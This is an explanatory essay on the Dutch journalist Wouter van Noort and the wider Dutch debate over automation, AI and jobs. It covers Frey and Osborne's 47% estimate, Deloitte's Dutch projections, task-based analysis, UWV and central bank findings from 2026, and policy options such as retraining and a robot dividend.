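# Wouter van Noort on automation, AI and the future of work

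## Van Noort's journalism and what he has written about work

Wouter van Noort (born 1985) is a Dutch journalist at the national newspaper NRC. He covered technology and economics there in the 2010s and published a book on smartphones in 2017. He also co-hosts the paper's podcast Future Affairs. His subjects relate to the public debate over whether robots, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) will take over people's work, and what workers, companies and the government in the Netherlands should do about it.

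The economist Robert Went (2015) wrote in *Robots* that this argument already alternated between reassuring accounts of what robots could do and panic, and that it was not always easy to tell fact from hype. Went worked at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up automation exposure and technological unemployment. Automation exposure is how much of an occupation's work a machine could technically do, not a forecast that the job will disappear. Technological unemployment is lasting unemployment that arises when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. Law, cost, habit and logistics can all keep a technically possible change from happening. Went's example was the refrigerator that orders its own milk, which people had talked about for at least 15 years but households still did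 not have. He therefore would not treat the best-known estimate of exposure, 47% of American jobs, by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, as a prediction.

### From technology reporter to opinion editor

Van Noort worked for the weekly magazine Elsevier and the public broadcaster NOS before joining NRC, according to *Wouter van Noort*, an author page written by his publisher, De Bezige Bij, around the time of the book. The page describes him as a writer on technology and economics, a frequent guest on the television talk show De Wereld Draait Door and a lecturer at Leiden University.

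It is unclear when Van Noort moved to NRC's opinion desk. The Org's *Wouter van Noort*, a profile on a website that collects company organisation charts, lists him as the desk's chief since 2015. That is hard to reconcile with the publisher's description from 2017, or with the Flemish newspaper De Morgen, which introduced him in January 2018 as NRC's technology journalist. Perhaps he joined the paper in 2015 and took the opinion post later. By October 2025 he was known as a columnist and opinion editor. Elena Freeman's *Who is Wouter van Noort?* (2025) uses both titles and lists his causes as climate change, sustainable urban development and biodiversity. Her profile is promotional, written for a company that ranks social media personalities, so it is better evidence for his job title than for his standing.

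His other activities also reflect the move from technology towards ecology. According to The Org, he has a background in political science and business studies and has given guest lectures on sustainability and media at several universities, including Leiden and TU Delft. He also founded Symbiotic Shift and a community initiative called Transcend, and he moderates public events.

Journa's index entry *Wouter van Noort* counts 428 articles by him in NRC, De Standaard, Psychologie Magazine and other outlets, but does not include their texts. What follows is based on interviews he gave, his publisher's account of the book, and podcast listings. It does not draw on any article he wrote about jobs.

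*AI verkleint de ongelijkheid* ("AI reduces inequality"), which turns up near Van Noort's name, is by Wouter van Bergen. It is an interview with the American economist David Autor, known for his research on the division of the labour market. Autor's remark there that he does not expect AI to take over our work entirely has no connection with Van Noort.

### The smartphone book, 2017

Van Noort's first book, *Is daar iemand?* ("Is anybody there?"), came out in April 2017. Its subtitle translates as "how the smartphone controls our lives". According to De Bezige Bij's *Is Anybody There?*, the book is a personal investigation of Van Noort's own smartphone use and its effects on his life, relationships and work. He also spoke with thinkers in psychology, economics and technology and visited some of the world's most powerful technology companies.

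The publisher's summary of the book links heavy phone use to poor concentration and stress, and names work among the things the phone disturbs. This is a different problem from automation, because the phone keeps interrupting people who still have jobs. The summary does not discuss employers needing fewer people.

It is harder to judge how strongly Van Noort put the case, because the Dutch and English blurbs differ. According to the Dutch blurb, which BookBeat reproduces for *Is daar iemand?*, people spend almost more time on Facebook than on eating, and there are signs that their phone behaviour has features of a collective addiction. The English version, aimed at foreign publishers, omits "almost" and says the behaviour has "all the characteristics" of a collective addiction. The Dutch wording is the safer guide, though it is also sales copy.

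Van Noort attributed the habit to deliberate design. 2Doc, a Dutch documentary site, introduces a radio item on the subject by saying he had discovered, for his book, that app developers do everything they can to make users addicted. That overstates his originality, since *Irresistible*, by Adam Alter of New York University, makes the same case about how companies build their products. Van Noort's own contribution was to try the thesis out on himself. In the week his book appeared, he read a personal column about his obsession with technology at a John Adams Institute evening devoted to Alter.

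The book also touches on AI. De Bezige Bij's page quotes a review from Elsevier, Van Noort's former employer, that praises what he has to say about data. The reviewer writes that data can save people from a heart attack but "could also make human decision-making redundant". This suggests that Van Noort discussed machines taking over decisions. Went, who also supplied a line of praise, called the book disconcerting, particularly on AI. Neither comment gives Van Noort's argument or specifies which decisions he had in mind.

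Even at face value, the reviewer's line is about decisions, not jobs. A system that spots a heart problem in a patient's data takes over one of the cardiologist's judgements, but the cardiologist still has other work to do. The line is consistent with cardiologists getting more patients, because the system finds people who would never have come in, and also with the hospital hiring fewer cardiologists.

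### What he told De Morgen, 2018

De Morgen quoted Van Noort at greater length in a series it ran in late January 2018. In the series, which began with *Zondagochtend pistolets, en dan aan de slag met de seksrobot*, the Belgian journalist Stef Selfslagh (2018) asked a panel of six experts how digital technology was changing people. Van Noort, then 32, was interviewed as a member of the panel, so the views he gave were his own. The series covered love, the brain and privacy, among other themes, but he did not discuss unemployment.

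The closest he came was a general remark about progress. He told Selfslagh that pessimism about technology is normal because every innovation is a form of "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for new products and firms replacing old ones. People look first at what they are losing and only later at what replaces it. Over the long run, he said, one cannot help being pleased, because in three centuries technology has made us healthier, richer and happier.

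Van Noort's remark is defensible as a summary of three centuries, at least on health and wealth, but it is of little use as a guide to the labour market. Technological unemployment depends on whether new work arrives before the people who lost the old work run out of savings or reach retirement. An average over 300 years can rise steadily while a generation of weavers does badly. Van Noort was answering a question about cultural gloom, so it would be unfair to judge the remark as a claim about employment, and just as wrong to cite it as his view that automation will create enough jobs.

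He was less optimistic about the present. He said society was still in its "digital puberty", experimenting without restraint and sometimes doing foolish things, such as playing Candy Crush for hours, and that it would take a while before people used technology only constructively.

He was more specific about attention, and here he did talk about work. He had attended the World Economic Forum in Davos, the annual meeting of political leaders and chief executives, in each of the previous two years, and he said everyone there was tapping at a smartphone during meetings. Phones, he said, disrupt the meetings of those who are supposed to solve the big problems of the time, as well as the small meetings of ordinary people. He added that these problems were growing more complex while attention spans shrank. His Davos observation is first-hand and easy to believe, but he offered no measurement in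 the interview to show that attention spans are shrinking across whole populations.

He also believed that the brain makes the connections it needs for new ideas while a person stares out of the window or walks, so deep concentration is best followed by idling. He thought smartphones get in the way of both, because their owners are never fully concentrated and never bored. When Selfslagh asked whether Silicon Valley was smothering human creativity on a planetary scale, Van Noort laughed and called that too strong. He said technology also exposes people to more of other people's ideas than ever and has made them better at "remix creativity", the clever combination of things that already exist. But he thought people came up with fundamentally new insights less often, and that original ideas are the ones that change the world.

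Van Noort argued that a person's total capacity should include both the biological brain and its tools, and that by this measure people know more than they used to. He therefore did not think that technology makes people stupid. An economist would recognise the idea of a tool that makes its user more capable, but Van Noort did not address whether employers would then want more or fewer such users.

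Another panel member, the technology entrepreneur Peter Hinssen, went much further. He observed that people once needed to be good at reading the weather, but no longer did after the barometer was invented. He asked why, since science increasingly shows that humans are chemical computers, it should be unthinkable that stronger computers will one day replace us. He was thinking more about the replacement of humanity than the loss of jobs. The remark is Hinssen's, though it could easily be misattributed to someone else on the page.

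Van Noort criticised technology companies most sharply. He said that no industry except tobacco so openly makes people addicted to its products, and that developers in Silicon Valley even borrow tricks from gambling. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, a fellow panellist, found the comparison with tobacco reasonable, since both industries make their products addictive on purpose to earn more. Katleen Gabriels, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology who was also on the panel, replied that smartphones do not cause cancer and that people are also on Facebook because their friends are there. Her second point is a real difficulty for Van Noort, because time spent on a phone does not by itself show that people are drawn by its design rather than by ordinary sociability.

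Van Noort had little faith that companies would restrain themselves. He cited Tristan Harris, a designer Google employed to make its product developers consider the ethics of their work. Harris gave up after three years, Van Noort said, because Google's business model kept taking priority over his standards. Van Noort therefore welcomed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which was due to take effect that May. He thought Europe was no digital pioneer but might have a role as a digital policeman. He was willing to pay Google for its services in return for privacy, but he objected that this would make privacy something for the well-off, when he believed it should be a basic right for everyone.

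This suggests that Van Noort trusted public rules more than companies' consciences and worried about who could afford the benefits of a technology, though none of it is labour policy. He might well favour sharing the gains of automation, but he did not say so to De Morgen.

### Future Affairs, and whose view is whose

Van Noort presents Future Affairs with Jessica van der Schalk. In a 2024 listing, NRC announced a season on consciousness and experience, drawing on science and philosophy. The four recent episodes covered quantum physics, geo-engineering as an emergency response to climate change, the designer Daan Roosegaarde and the future of the web, but none was about work. All four are dated 9 August 2024, which is probably when they were uploaded rather than first broadcast.

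The episode on the web shows the difference between a host's questions, his guests' claims and his own views, which readers of journalism easily confuse. For NRC's *Future Affairs LIVE*, the hosts spoke with Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Sebastiaan van der Lans before an audience at Felix Meritis, a cultural centre in Amsterdam. They asked how to repair the internet. The question assumes that the internet is broken, but a host can ask it to give the guests something to respond to, so it commits him to very little. Any remedy that Dutilh Novaes or Van der Lans proposed is that guest's claim, and a nod from Van Noort or a move to the next question would not show that he agreed.

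Van Noort's own views on the same subject are clearer in interviews where he answers the questions. In his conversation with Selfslagh, he said that he would pay for Google's services and that privacy should be a basic right. The same caution applies to his work on the opinion desk, since an editor can publish an essay on basic income or robot taxes because he thinks it worth reading, without agreeing with it.

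The dates of Van Noort's statements matter because he has changed his mind before. In the same interview, he said he had long believed that privacy was dead and that people were only grumbling for form's sake, until the European law changed his mind. He gave his views on machines and people in January 2018, nearly five years before the release of ChatGPT, and they may have changed since.

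## Which jobs machines could take over

It is not known which jobs Van Noort thinks machines could take over, and no comment by him has been found on the studies that made this a public issue. Other journalists covered the question in NRC. Pelgrim (2019), for example, reported that DenkWerk, a think tank of young entrepreneurs and experienced executives, welcomed the loss of jobs to technology because care, education, IT and engineering were short of staff.

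The Dutch debate during his years as a technology reporter goes back largely to one American number, Frey and Osborne's 47%.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne published *The Future of Employment* in September 2013. They started from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation and scores the abilities the work requires. After matching it to employment statistics, they had 702 occupations.

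They then met machine-learning researchers in Oxford and went through the task descriptions of 70 occupations. An occupation got a 1 if the group thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only occupations they felt confident about.

Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to extend these labels to the remaining occupations. They picked nine O*NET characteristics, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent things they believed computers did badly: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creative work and dealing with people. They fitted the model to the relationship between these scores and the 1s and 0s, then used it to calculate each occupation's probability of being automatable. Occupations that needed little dexterity, originality or persuasion had probabilities close to 1.

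Finally, they classed every occupation with a probability above 0.7 as "high risk". Those occupations accounted for 47% of US employment. This figure is not the expected share of jobs lost, because it includes everyone in an occupation at 0.71 and no one in an occupation at 0.69.

Frey and Osborne also tested the model on labels they had held back, and it predicted them well. The test showed that the model reproduced the experts' judgments consistently, but it could not establish whether those judgments about computers were right, which nobody could check in 2013.

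Frey and Osborne gave a vaguer time span than most Dutch accounts of their estimate. They wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Went turned this into 15 years, and the economist Barbara Baarsma (2015), in *Robotangst* ("Robot fear"), made it 20. The IT trade site Computable came closest with 10 to 20 years, though it also wrote that robots would completely replace a large part of traditional jobs. All three dropped the word "unspecified". Without a date, it is hard to say when the estimate would have failed, and the 13 years that have now passed fall between one decade and two.

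### Three million Dutch jobs

In the autumn of 2014, the accountancy firm Deloitte applied the Oxford study's method to the Netherlands. It concluded that two to three million jobs would disappear over the coming decades, according to DutchNews.nl's *Robots will take over up to three million Dutch jobs* (2014). Deloitte's examples were fruit pickers, post sorters and bookkeepers. It expected young people with part-time jobs to suffer most, because their work tends to be repetitive.

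A conversion of this kind usually gives each Dutch occupation the score of its American counterpart and then counts the Dutch workers in it. The scores still reflect what a group in Oxford, working from American job descriptions, judged a machine could do. The Netherlands had roughly eight million people in work at the time, so Deloitte's range was between a quarter and well over a third of them. Two journalists at the newspaper de Volkskrant also converted Frey and Osborne's results and, as Baarsma recounts, arrived at one job in four. The two conversions could therefore differ by up to a million jobs.

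Within about a year, an estimate of exposure to automation had also become a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne had written "potentially automatable", but the headline was that robots "will take over" the jobs. At about the same time, Lodewijk Asscher, then minister of social affairs, warned that many jobs would disappear. Baarsma traces his speech to Frey and Osborne, and Roel Schouteten (2015), in *Robotisering*, describes it as a scenario of large-scale technological unemployment.

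Deloitte later applied the idea to education. It found that nearly 300,000 students were training for work that robots or computers would take over within 20 years, according to DutchNews.nl's *Nearly 300,000 students could lose their jobs to a robot or IT* (2016). Of these students, 174,000 were at vocational colleges, where Deloitte expected many courses to become obsolete.

The WRR was more cautious. According to a DutchNews.nl summary of its report (December 2015), the council found that automation was moving more slowly and in different ways than forecasters had predicted.

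### Counting occupations or counting tasks

Schouteten, of Radboud University, wrote his piece to introduce a debate in a Dutch journal of labour studies. He complained that popular discussion went straight from "it is technically possible" to "it will happen". This left out what he called "organizational choice", employers' freedom to decide how to arrange work.

Three of the contributors, Jos Benders, Steven Dhondt and Geert Van Hootegem, objected to Frey and Osborne's decision to count occupations. The three preferred a task-based approach, which studies the tasks people have to do and how organisations group those tasks into jobs.

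An invented occupation shows the difference. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers, each with ten tasks that take equal time. Software can do six of them:

- registering the claim
- checking the policy
- calculating the payment
- asking for missing documents
- writing standard letters
- updating the file

It cannot calm an upset customer, inspect disputed damage, negotiate with a garage or decide whether to accuse someone of fraud.

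The occupation method leaves out the ten tasks and uses only the nine general characteristics. If these resemble those of occupations that the experts labelled 1, the model might give claims handlers a probability of 0.8, and all 1,000 jobs would then count as at risk. If the Oxford group had labelled the occupation by hand, they should have given it a 0, because software can't do four of the tasks. A researcher using the task-based approach would report that software can do 60% of the work, and would count 1,000 changed jobs.

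Neither method gives the number of people the insurer will need. If the number of claims stays the same and the insurer bundles the four remaining tasks into full-time jobs, 400 people can do the work. If it uses the freed time to properly check claims it used to approve with little scrutiny, it may keep all 1,000. In the first case, 600 jobs can go even though software cannot fully do any of them, so the task-based approach is less reassuring than people often suggest.

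### What technical possibility leaves open

Went accepted that a figure like 47% might follow if everything technically possible happened, but said that law, cost and habit hinder this, as with his refrigerator. He added that nobody could yet picture the tasks and jobs that would appear in the coming decades, and that Charlie Chaplin had made the same mistake in *Modern Times* as Frey and Osborne.

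Dutch evidence from the time supports him on adoption. In a large survey of Dutch companies, the sociologist Dekker (2016) found that 0.8% had used robots and 16.2% had used automation. Dekker concluded that robots still had little effect on the labour market.

A good reply to Went, though, is that an estimate of exposure can still help rank occupations even if it is useless as a count. If law, cost and habit slow automation by about the same amount in every occupation, the most exposed ones will still face pressure first, and a government or a school can plan for that.

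These obstacles are not equal. A company that wants a robot has to buy it, install it and make room for it, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. *AI-gebruik blijft stijgen, begeleiding blijft achter* (2026) ("AI use keeps rising, guidance lags behind"), from the Dutch benefits agency UWV, reports on a survey of 3,551 employers from autumn 2025. The share of employers with no AI use fell from 60% to 34% in a year, while the share with moderate to very high use doubled from 16% to 32%.

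Many workers start using AI without waiting for their employer. UWV cites a figure from Statistics Netherlands (CBS) that 56% of employees use AI in their work. Went's objection is therefore weaker for office software than it was for robots. It still applies, because UWV also found that dealing with data security and privacy law and redesigning work processes take time, and that many pilot projects fail.

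### What UWV and the central bank found in 2026

UWV's findings fit the task-based approach. The agency concluded in earlier research, and repeats in its March 2026 publication, that AI will affect work in every sector but rarely replaces a job entirely. Frank Verduijn, a labour market adviser at UWV, told the broadcaster EO that few whole jobs disappear, but separate tasks do in almost every occupation. He gave the example of a junior employee at a law firm who searches through legislation for the lawyers, a task ChatGPT can already do. Ton Wilthagen, a professor of labour market studies, replied in the same item that the effect is far from equal everywhere, because AI "has no arms and legs" and the Netherlands has large care and construction sectors.

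Employers' answers show the same divide. In information and communication, 42% told UWV they used AI to a high or very high degree, compared with 3% or less in construction, where UWV saw little that AI could efficiently do for a bricklayer or carpenter. Banks are concentrating on customer contact, administration and the teams that check for money laundering. UWV's examples from business services include KPMG, which negotiated a lower fee with its own auditor on the grounds that AI had made the audit more efficient.

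In the same survey, 29% of employers expected AI to change jobs strongly within five years, 15% expected new jobs and 10% expected jobs to disappear. All three shares had risen since 2024. In public administration, 28% expected jobs to disappear, which UWV links to the many administrative, legal, financial and IT staff who work there. These are shares of employers, and a café with three employees counts the same as a ministry, so the 10% cannot be read as a share of jobs.

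NL Times' *AI* (2026) reported in June that UWV had found in 2025 that AI was replacing graphic designers, translators and copywriters, and that it added advertising and customer service in 2026. *AI pushing more graduates onto benefits, says UWV* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that by November the list of threatened work also included accountants and junior lawyers. UWV expected financial services to lose more jobs than any other sector. It expected the tech sector to add the most, because companies need AI advisers and specialists in data and security. AI now does some of the programming in that sector, so an occupation can be highly exposed even where total employment is growing.

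The Dutch central bank, DNB, published its own estimate on 2 November. Gore-Langton reports that a quarter of Dutch workers have jobs in which AI can speed up at least half of the tasks. The claims handlers, with six tasks out of ten, would be among them. AI can speed up a task without taking it over, and DNB stated that its measure does not show whether jobs will be lost. One main conclusion, according to the news agency report on Nieuws.nl, is that the consequences for the labour market are still partly uncertain.

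Workers also distinguish between tasks and jobs. Dagblad010's *Hoog opgeleid, lage werkloosheid, toch onzeker* (2026), an item marked as PR that cites CBS, reports that just over 45% of graduates think AI can take over part of their work, but only about 4% think it can take over the whole job. These are impressions, and people may misjudge how replaceable they are.

### Which predictions no longer hold

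Forecasters in the 2010s were most clearly wrong about whose jobs would be exposed. In *De robots zijn welkom mits* ("Robots are welcome, provided"), Joop Schippers (2014) saw some consensus that jobs would shrink for people with vocational training and that much of the new work would go to graduates. Deloitte pointed to administrative and lower-level service work, and Asscher to the lower and middle classes. DNB now finds the reverse. Gore-Langton reports that 62% of the people in the most exposed occupations are graduates, while the figure for all Dutch workers is 45%. Levels and Schokker (2026) similarly contrast robots, which mainly replaced low-skilled routine tasks, with AI, which can do parts of highly skilled and non-routine work.

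The mistake was already in Frey and Osborne's nine characteristics. They assumed computers lacked originality, so their model gave graphic designers an 8% probability of automation, and writers and application developers 4% each. Software now writes code, advertising copy and translations and produces images, so such work is no longer technically out of reach. Bricklayers scored 82% and veterinary assistants 86%. Jacobs reports in *UWV reveals most promising professions in the Netherlands for 2026* that both are becoming more sought after. A reader of the 2013 list would not have expected a shortage of bricklayers, though the shortage does not prove that no machine could lay bricks.

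Other predictions on the list have proved more accurate. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% risk of automation, and UWV now counts them among the threatened occupations. Lawyers scored under 4% and paralegals 94%, but the junior lawyers on UWV's list do much of the searching and preparation that paralegals do in the United States. The model was roughly right about that work, although it would have rated a junior Dutch lawyer as low-risk based on job title.

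Levels and Schokker warn that language models still make things up, learn biases from their data and reason in ways that are hard to inspect, which makes replacement risky in some occupations and sometimes impossible. These flaws are a good reason to keep a person checking the output, but they are a less reliable basis for predicting which professions are safe, because the error rate depends on the model and the models keep changing. UWV's conclusion that AI rarely replaces a whole job has the same weakness, since it is based on research from 2025. If software also learns to negotiate with the garage, for example, it could do seven of the claims handlers' ten tasks.

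## Whether automation causes lasting unemployment, and what the Netherlands could do

Neither Van Noort's 2018 interview with De Morgen nor his publisher's summary of the smartphone book gives his view on technological unemployment, or on what workers, companies and the government should do about it. He may well have discussed technological unemployment in his articles for NRC.

Economists who disagree about the risk of lasting unemployment mostly disagree about the relative size of two effects. Automation reduces demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect), but increases it by lowering prices, raising incomes or creating new tasks (the compensation effect). Lasting unemployment follows only if displacement exceeds compensation for years. Forecasts of mass job loss often count only displacement.

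### The arithmetic

Suppose 100 workers in a factory make 100 units a week, and a new machine raises each worker's output by 25%. If customers still want 100 units, 80 workers are enough (100 ÷ 1.25) and 20 lose their jobs. If demand rises to 150 units, the factory needs 120 workers (150 ÷ 1.25), 20 more than it had. Employment in the factory grows only if demand grows faster than productivity, which here means to more than 125 units.

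Whether demand can grow that much depends on the product. Assume wages are the factory's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls by 20%, because 80 workers now make what used to take 100. To keep all 100 workers, the factory needs that price cut to raise sales by 25%. That is plausible for air travel, which many people would buy more of if they could afford it, but unlikely for table salt.

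Jobs can also come back elsewhere. If each worker earns €500 a week, the factory's wage bill falls from €50,000 to €40,000. If the factory passes the full saving on through lower prices, customers who still buy 100 units have €10,000 a week left over. Spending that on work that people do for the same wage, such as childcare, pays for 20 jobs. Compensation then cancels displacement exactly, even though the factory never rehires anyone. If the factory keeps its price the same, the €10,000 goes to the owners as profit, and the outcome depends on whether they spend it, invest it or leave it in the bank.

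The 20 people who lose their jobs may not be the 20 who get the new ones. In his 2014 essay *De robots zijn welkom mits*, Schippers expected new work in designing, testing and programming robots, and perhaps in leisure, but he thought the gains might be even harder to predict than the losses. He considered retraining very necessary, but even with it, he expected people to move smoothly into new work only occasionally, and many to be unemployed at least temporarily. Others may find work quickly but at lower pay, in which case automation has hurt them without raising the unemployment figures.

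### Whether AI breaks the pattern

In Radboud University's *You have to take society's unfounded fears seriously*, the economist André van Hoorn points out that typesetters and lamplighters have disappeared without causing permanent unemployment, and that people now work in new jobs such as UX developer (a designer of how software looks and responds) and influencer. He is right about the long run, but the transition is a little less comforting, since many nineteenth-century Europeans who could not find work at home emigrated to America.

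Other writers thought the pattern had already broken. Malcorps (2018), in *De robotrevolutie*, summarised the pessimists' case for Flemish readers. Researchers at Citigroup concluded in 2015 that "This Time is Different", because they had found that American economic growth no longer automatically brought jobs from the late 1990s onwards. The writer Martin Ford made a similar case in *Rise of the Robots*, arguing that automation was now moving much faster. But by the end of 2019 unemployment in the United States had fallen to about 3.5%, its lowest level in half a century, so jobless growth had not become the norm.

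A better reason to think AI could be different, which doesn't depend on those figures, is that it might learn new tasks about as fast as companies invent them. Compensation requires work that people can do and machines cannot. The factory's machine could make units but could not look after children or write advertisements, so the money it saved ended up paying people. If AI systems did learn that fast, demand for the factory's product could rise to 150 units while software and robots supplied the extra 50, and the customers' €10,000 could go to a tutoring app instead of a tutor. Van Hoorn's examples, UX developers and influencers, are not very reassuring, because both produce things on a screen, where AI is strongest.

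The usual reply is that the tasks machines cannot do limit the whole process. At the insurer, software can do six of the claims handlers' ten equally long tasks. Even if it did all six instantly and for free, the other four would still take 40% of the old hours, so each handler could settle at most 2.5 times as many claims. Wilthagen's remark that AI has no arms and legs applies the same idea to the whole country. An architect's software may draw houses in seconds, but the number of houses built still depends on the bricklayers.

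The ceiling means that some human work remains, but not necessarily enough. The insurer would need 2.5 times as many claims to keep all 1,000 handlers busy, and its customers are unlikely to have that many more accidents. If software could do nine of the ten tasks, the insurer would need ten times as many claims. The reply is therefore more convincing for a whole economy, where people and money can move to care or construction, than for one occupation. It also weakens each time a machine learns one of the remaining tasks.

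### What has happened to Dutch jobs

In *Wie houdt z'n baan?* ("Who will keep their job?"), an analysis for the magazine Maarten!, De Koning (2026) wrote that there was still plenty of work in the Netherlands in 2026. He saw a threat of recession because of the war in the Middle East, and thought AI could cost many jobs in the longer term. So far this does not look like lasting technological unemployment.

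De Koning also saw a good deal of hidden unemployment among people classed as unfit for work and among part-timers. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) counts people as unemployed only if they have no paid work, have recently looked for it and can start soon. A translator who loses half her clients is not counted, and neither is one who loses them all and stops looking for work. A low unemployment rate therefore rules out mass redundancy but not a slow loss of hours. A recession would make the rate harder to interpret, since companies would be dismissing people because of both the downturn and automation.

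The clearest warning concerns people at the start of their careers. EO reported that, according to UWV, starter jobs are becoming scarcer, partly because of AI. Verduijn named young IT workers as well as junior staff at law firms. Gore-Langton reported that in November 2026 UWV also linked AI to a rise in the number of graduates on benefits.

These findings partly concern different groups. To receive Dutch unemployment benefit, a person must normally have worked in at least 26 of the previous 36 weeks. Someone who leaves university and never finds a first job will often not qualify, unless a student job counts, so benefit figures can miss the people most hurt by a shortage of starter jobs. However, the Dagblad010 item on graduates' worries described their unemployment as low, so a rise from that level is not yet a crisis.

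It is also hard to say how much of the fall in starter jobs is due to AI. Employers who fear a recession often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners first. A good test would compare junior and senior hiring within two groups of occupations: those where AI can do much of the work and those where it can do little. If AI is the cause, the gap between juniors and seniors should widen mainly in the first group, whereas a weak economy should widen it in both.

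The banks have announced the largest cuts. De Koning reports that ABN Amro will cut 5,200 full-time jobs over the coming years, a fifth of its total, and that ING, ASN Bank and Triodos are together cutting a few thousand more. This fits UWV's expectation of heavy job losses in financial services. But banks can also cut jobs because they are closing branches, merging departments or trying to please shareholders, so we can't tell from the announcements how many of these jobs AI is replacing.

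The number of jobs a company cuts doesn't show what will happen to the people who held them. If a compliance officer leaves ABN Amro and finds similar work at an insurer within two months, the bank has one job fewer but the country has almost no extra unemployment. The Netherlands has nearly ten million people in work, so the loss of 5,200 jobs at ABN Amro would affect about one in 2,000 of them. It could still be serious for a town with a large bank office, or for a 55-year-old who has worked mostly with one bank's systems.

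### What employers expect and workers fear

Employers worldwide expect 217 million new jobs and the loss of 128 million over the next five years, a net gain of 89 million, according to Nieuws.nl's *WEF* (2026), a news agency report on a World Economic Forum publication. These totals cover all causes, so they don't show that AI creates more jobs than it takes, as the article suggests. Employers give AI as the biggest reason for jobs disappearing, but that doesn't mean AI accounts for the 217 million new ones.

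The expected gain is also the difference between two large guesses, and it would disappear if there were 41% fewer new jobs than employers expect. Employers know more about which of their own departments they plan to shrink than about what companies that do not yet exist will hire people to do, so they could underestimate the gain as easily as overestimate it. These figures are global. UWV's survey of Dutch employers is more relevant to the Netherlands, and in it, too, more employers expected new jobs than expected jobs to disappear.

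How many workers say they fear losing their job to AI depends heavily on the question. EenVandaag's *4 op 10 met kantoorbaan denken dat AI hun baan zal innemen* (2026) reports a survey of more than 22,000 members of the television programme's opinion panel. Of those in "theoretical" jobs, roughly those that call for academic or professional training, 42% thought AI would do their job wholly or partly in the future. The headline translates as "4 in 10 with an office job think AI will take their job", which omits the word "partly".

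In the CBS figures, far more graduates thought AI could take over part of their work than all of it. The two surveys asked different groups, but EenVandaag's 42% probably also consists largely of people who expect to lose some tasks. NPO Radio 1's *Vrees voor impact AI op banenmarkt* covers a survey by OpenUp, an online psychology service, in which just over one in ten of some 1,500 workers worried about the future of their job. Worry was most common in finance and advertising, where UWV also sees AI replacing work. This suggests the fears are not random, but they are not evidence that the jobs will disappear.

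EenVandaag also found that the number of people who use an AI tool every day had doubled in nine months. This growth is a better reason for caution than the fears are, because employment figures for 2026 partly reflect decisions that companies made when far fewer of their staff were using AI.

### The WRR's agenda and DenkWerk's shortage

The WRR (2015) addressed this question in *De robot de baas*, a collection of studies and interviews whose authors are responsible for their own chapters. According to Computable, the council thought it unlikely that half of all jobs would disappear within two decades, because the pace of change was slower than that and new jobs would appear. It expected the nature of work to change and recommended a "robot agenda" to help people work better with robots. The forecast has held up well more than halfway through that period, but it was made before generative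 AI. The collection's chapter on technology and the Dutch labour market, by Wiljan van den Berge and Bas ter Weel, covers 1999 to 2014.

Part of the Dutch debate in 2015 was about the Netherlands having too few robots. A passage in the chapter by Went (2015), possibly by another contributor, cites 93 industrial robots per 10,000 workers in the Netherlands, compared with 282 in Germany. It calls for more robots to benefit the economy, care and education. It also calls for retraining highly educated people as well as others, because robots could take over intelligent work too, which many forecasters missed at the time.

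DenkWerk went further and treated automation as a remedy for staff shortages. In *Over tien jaar is half Nederland niet meer geschikt voor zijn werk* ("In ten years half the Netherlands will no longer be fit for its work"), Pelgrim (2019) reports the think tank's view that everyone could benefit, but that this would take large investments, including by workers themselves. One question behind its advice was what happens when the labour force stops growing. In the factory example, a country with no spare workers needs the 20 who leave to staff its hospitals and schools, and automation makes them available.

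DenkWerk's argument is sound for the totals, but AI mainly frees up office workers, while many of the shortages are in jobs that need a diploma, physical strength or a willingness to work nights. Six thousand surplus bank employees therefore can't simply fill six thousand nursing vacancies. AI may still ease the nursing shortage if it takes over enough paperwork to give existing nurses more time with patients, but that relief would come from using AI in hospitals rather than from cutting jobs at the bank.

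### What five policies would fix

**Retraining** is meant to fix this mismatch between the people who lose work and the vacancies that exist. Schippers doubts that people can move smoothly into new jobs, and it is also hard to choose what to teach them. Ten years ago Deloitte expected many vocational courses to become obsolete, but employers now want more bricklayers. A government that had moved vocational students into graphic design would not have helped them. Funding is another problem. DenkWerk asked whether it is wise for an employer to invest in training, and employers have reason to hesitate, since a newly trained worker can leave for a competitor. That is an argument for public money or for funds that a whole sector pays into.

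**A shorter working week** is meant to share out work when there is too little of it. The factory could keep all 100 workers on 32 hours instead of 40 and still make 100 units. If they keep their weekly pay, they get the entire productivity gain as free time, and nothing is left for lower prices. If they keep their hourly pay, each loses €100 a week. The main objection is that the policy suits a country with too little work, whereas the Netherlands in 2026 is short of staff and already has the shortest average working week in the European Union. A nurse who works 20% fewer hours leaves a gap in the rota unless a machine makes up for it.

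**Employee shareholding** would give workers part of the gains from automation. If more income goes to the owners of machines and less to workers, workers can protect themselves by owning some of the machines. But the payments may be small. Suppose the factory's 100 original workers own a tenth of it, and the €10,000 saving becomes profit. Their share is €1,000 a week, or €10 each, while 20 of them have lost a weekly wage of €500. Shareholding also concentrates risk, because a worker whose employer fails loses both job and savings, and it gives nothing to teachers, civil servants or graduates who haven't been hired by a company.

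**A robot dividend**, a payment by companies into a social fund that shares the gains of automation, could reach those people. A 25% levy on the same profit would raise €2,500 a week, or €125 for each of the 20 who lost their jobs. The main objection is that it is hard to define which technology to charge for. An inspector can count robot arms, but an AI system that drafts letters is part of an ordinary software subscription, and the same program may replace one employee and help another. A levy on the technology itself would also discourage companies from adopting it. A levy on profits would not require such a definition, but it is hard to distinguish from corporation tax, and companies can move profits abroad.

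**Technology designed to complement workers** is closest to the WRR's robot agenda. It is meant to prevent the damage instead of repairing it, by having companies develop tools that make people better at their work. Such tools don't automatically protect jobs. If a tool makes every worker 25% more productive and demand stays the same, 80 people can do the work of 100, whether the tool is called an assistant or a replacement. Design matters more where it lets people do something they couldn't do before, such as a district nurse making a diagnosis that used to require a hospital visit. The government has some influence over this as a buyer of technology for care and education, but much less over what a bank buys.

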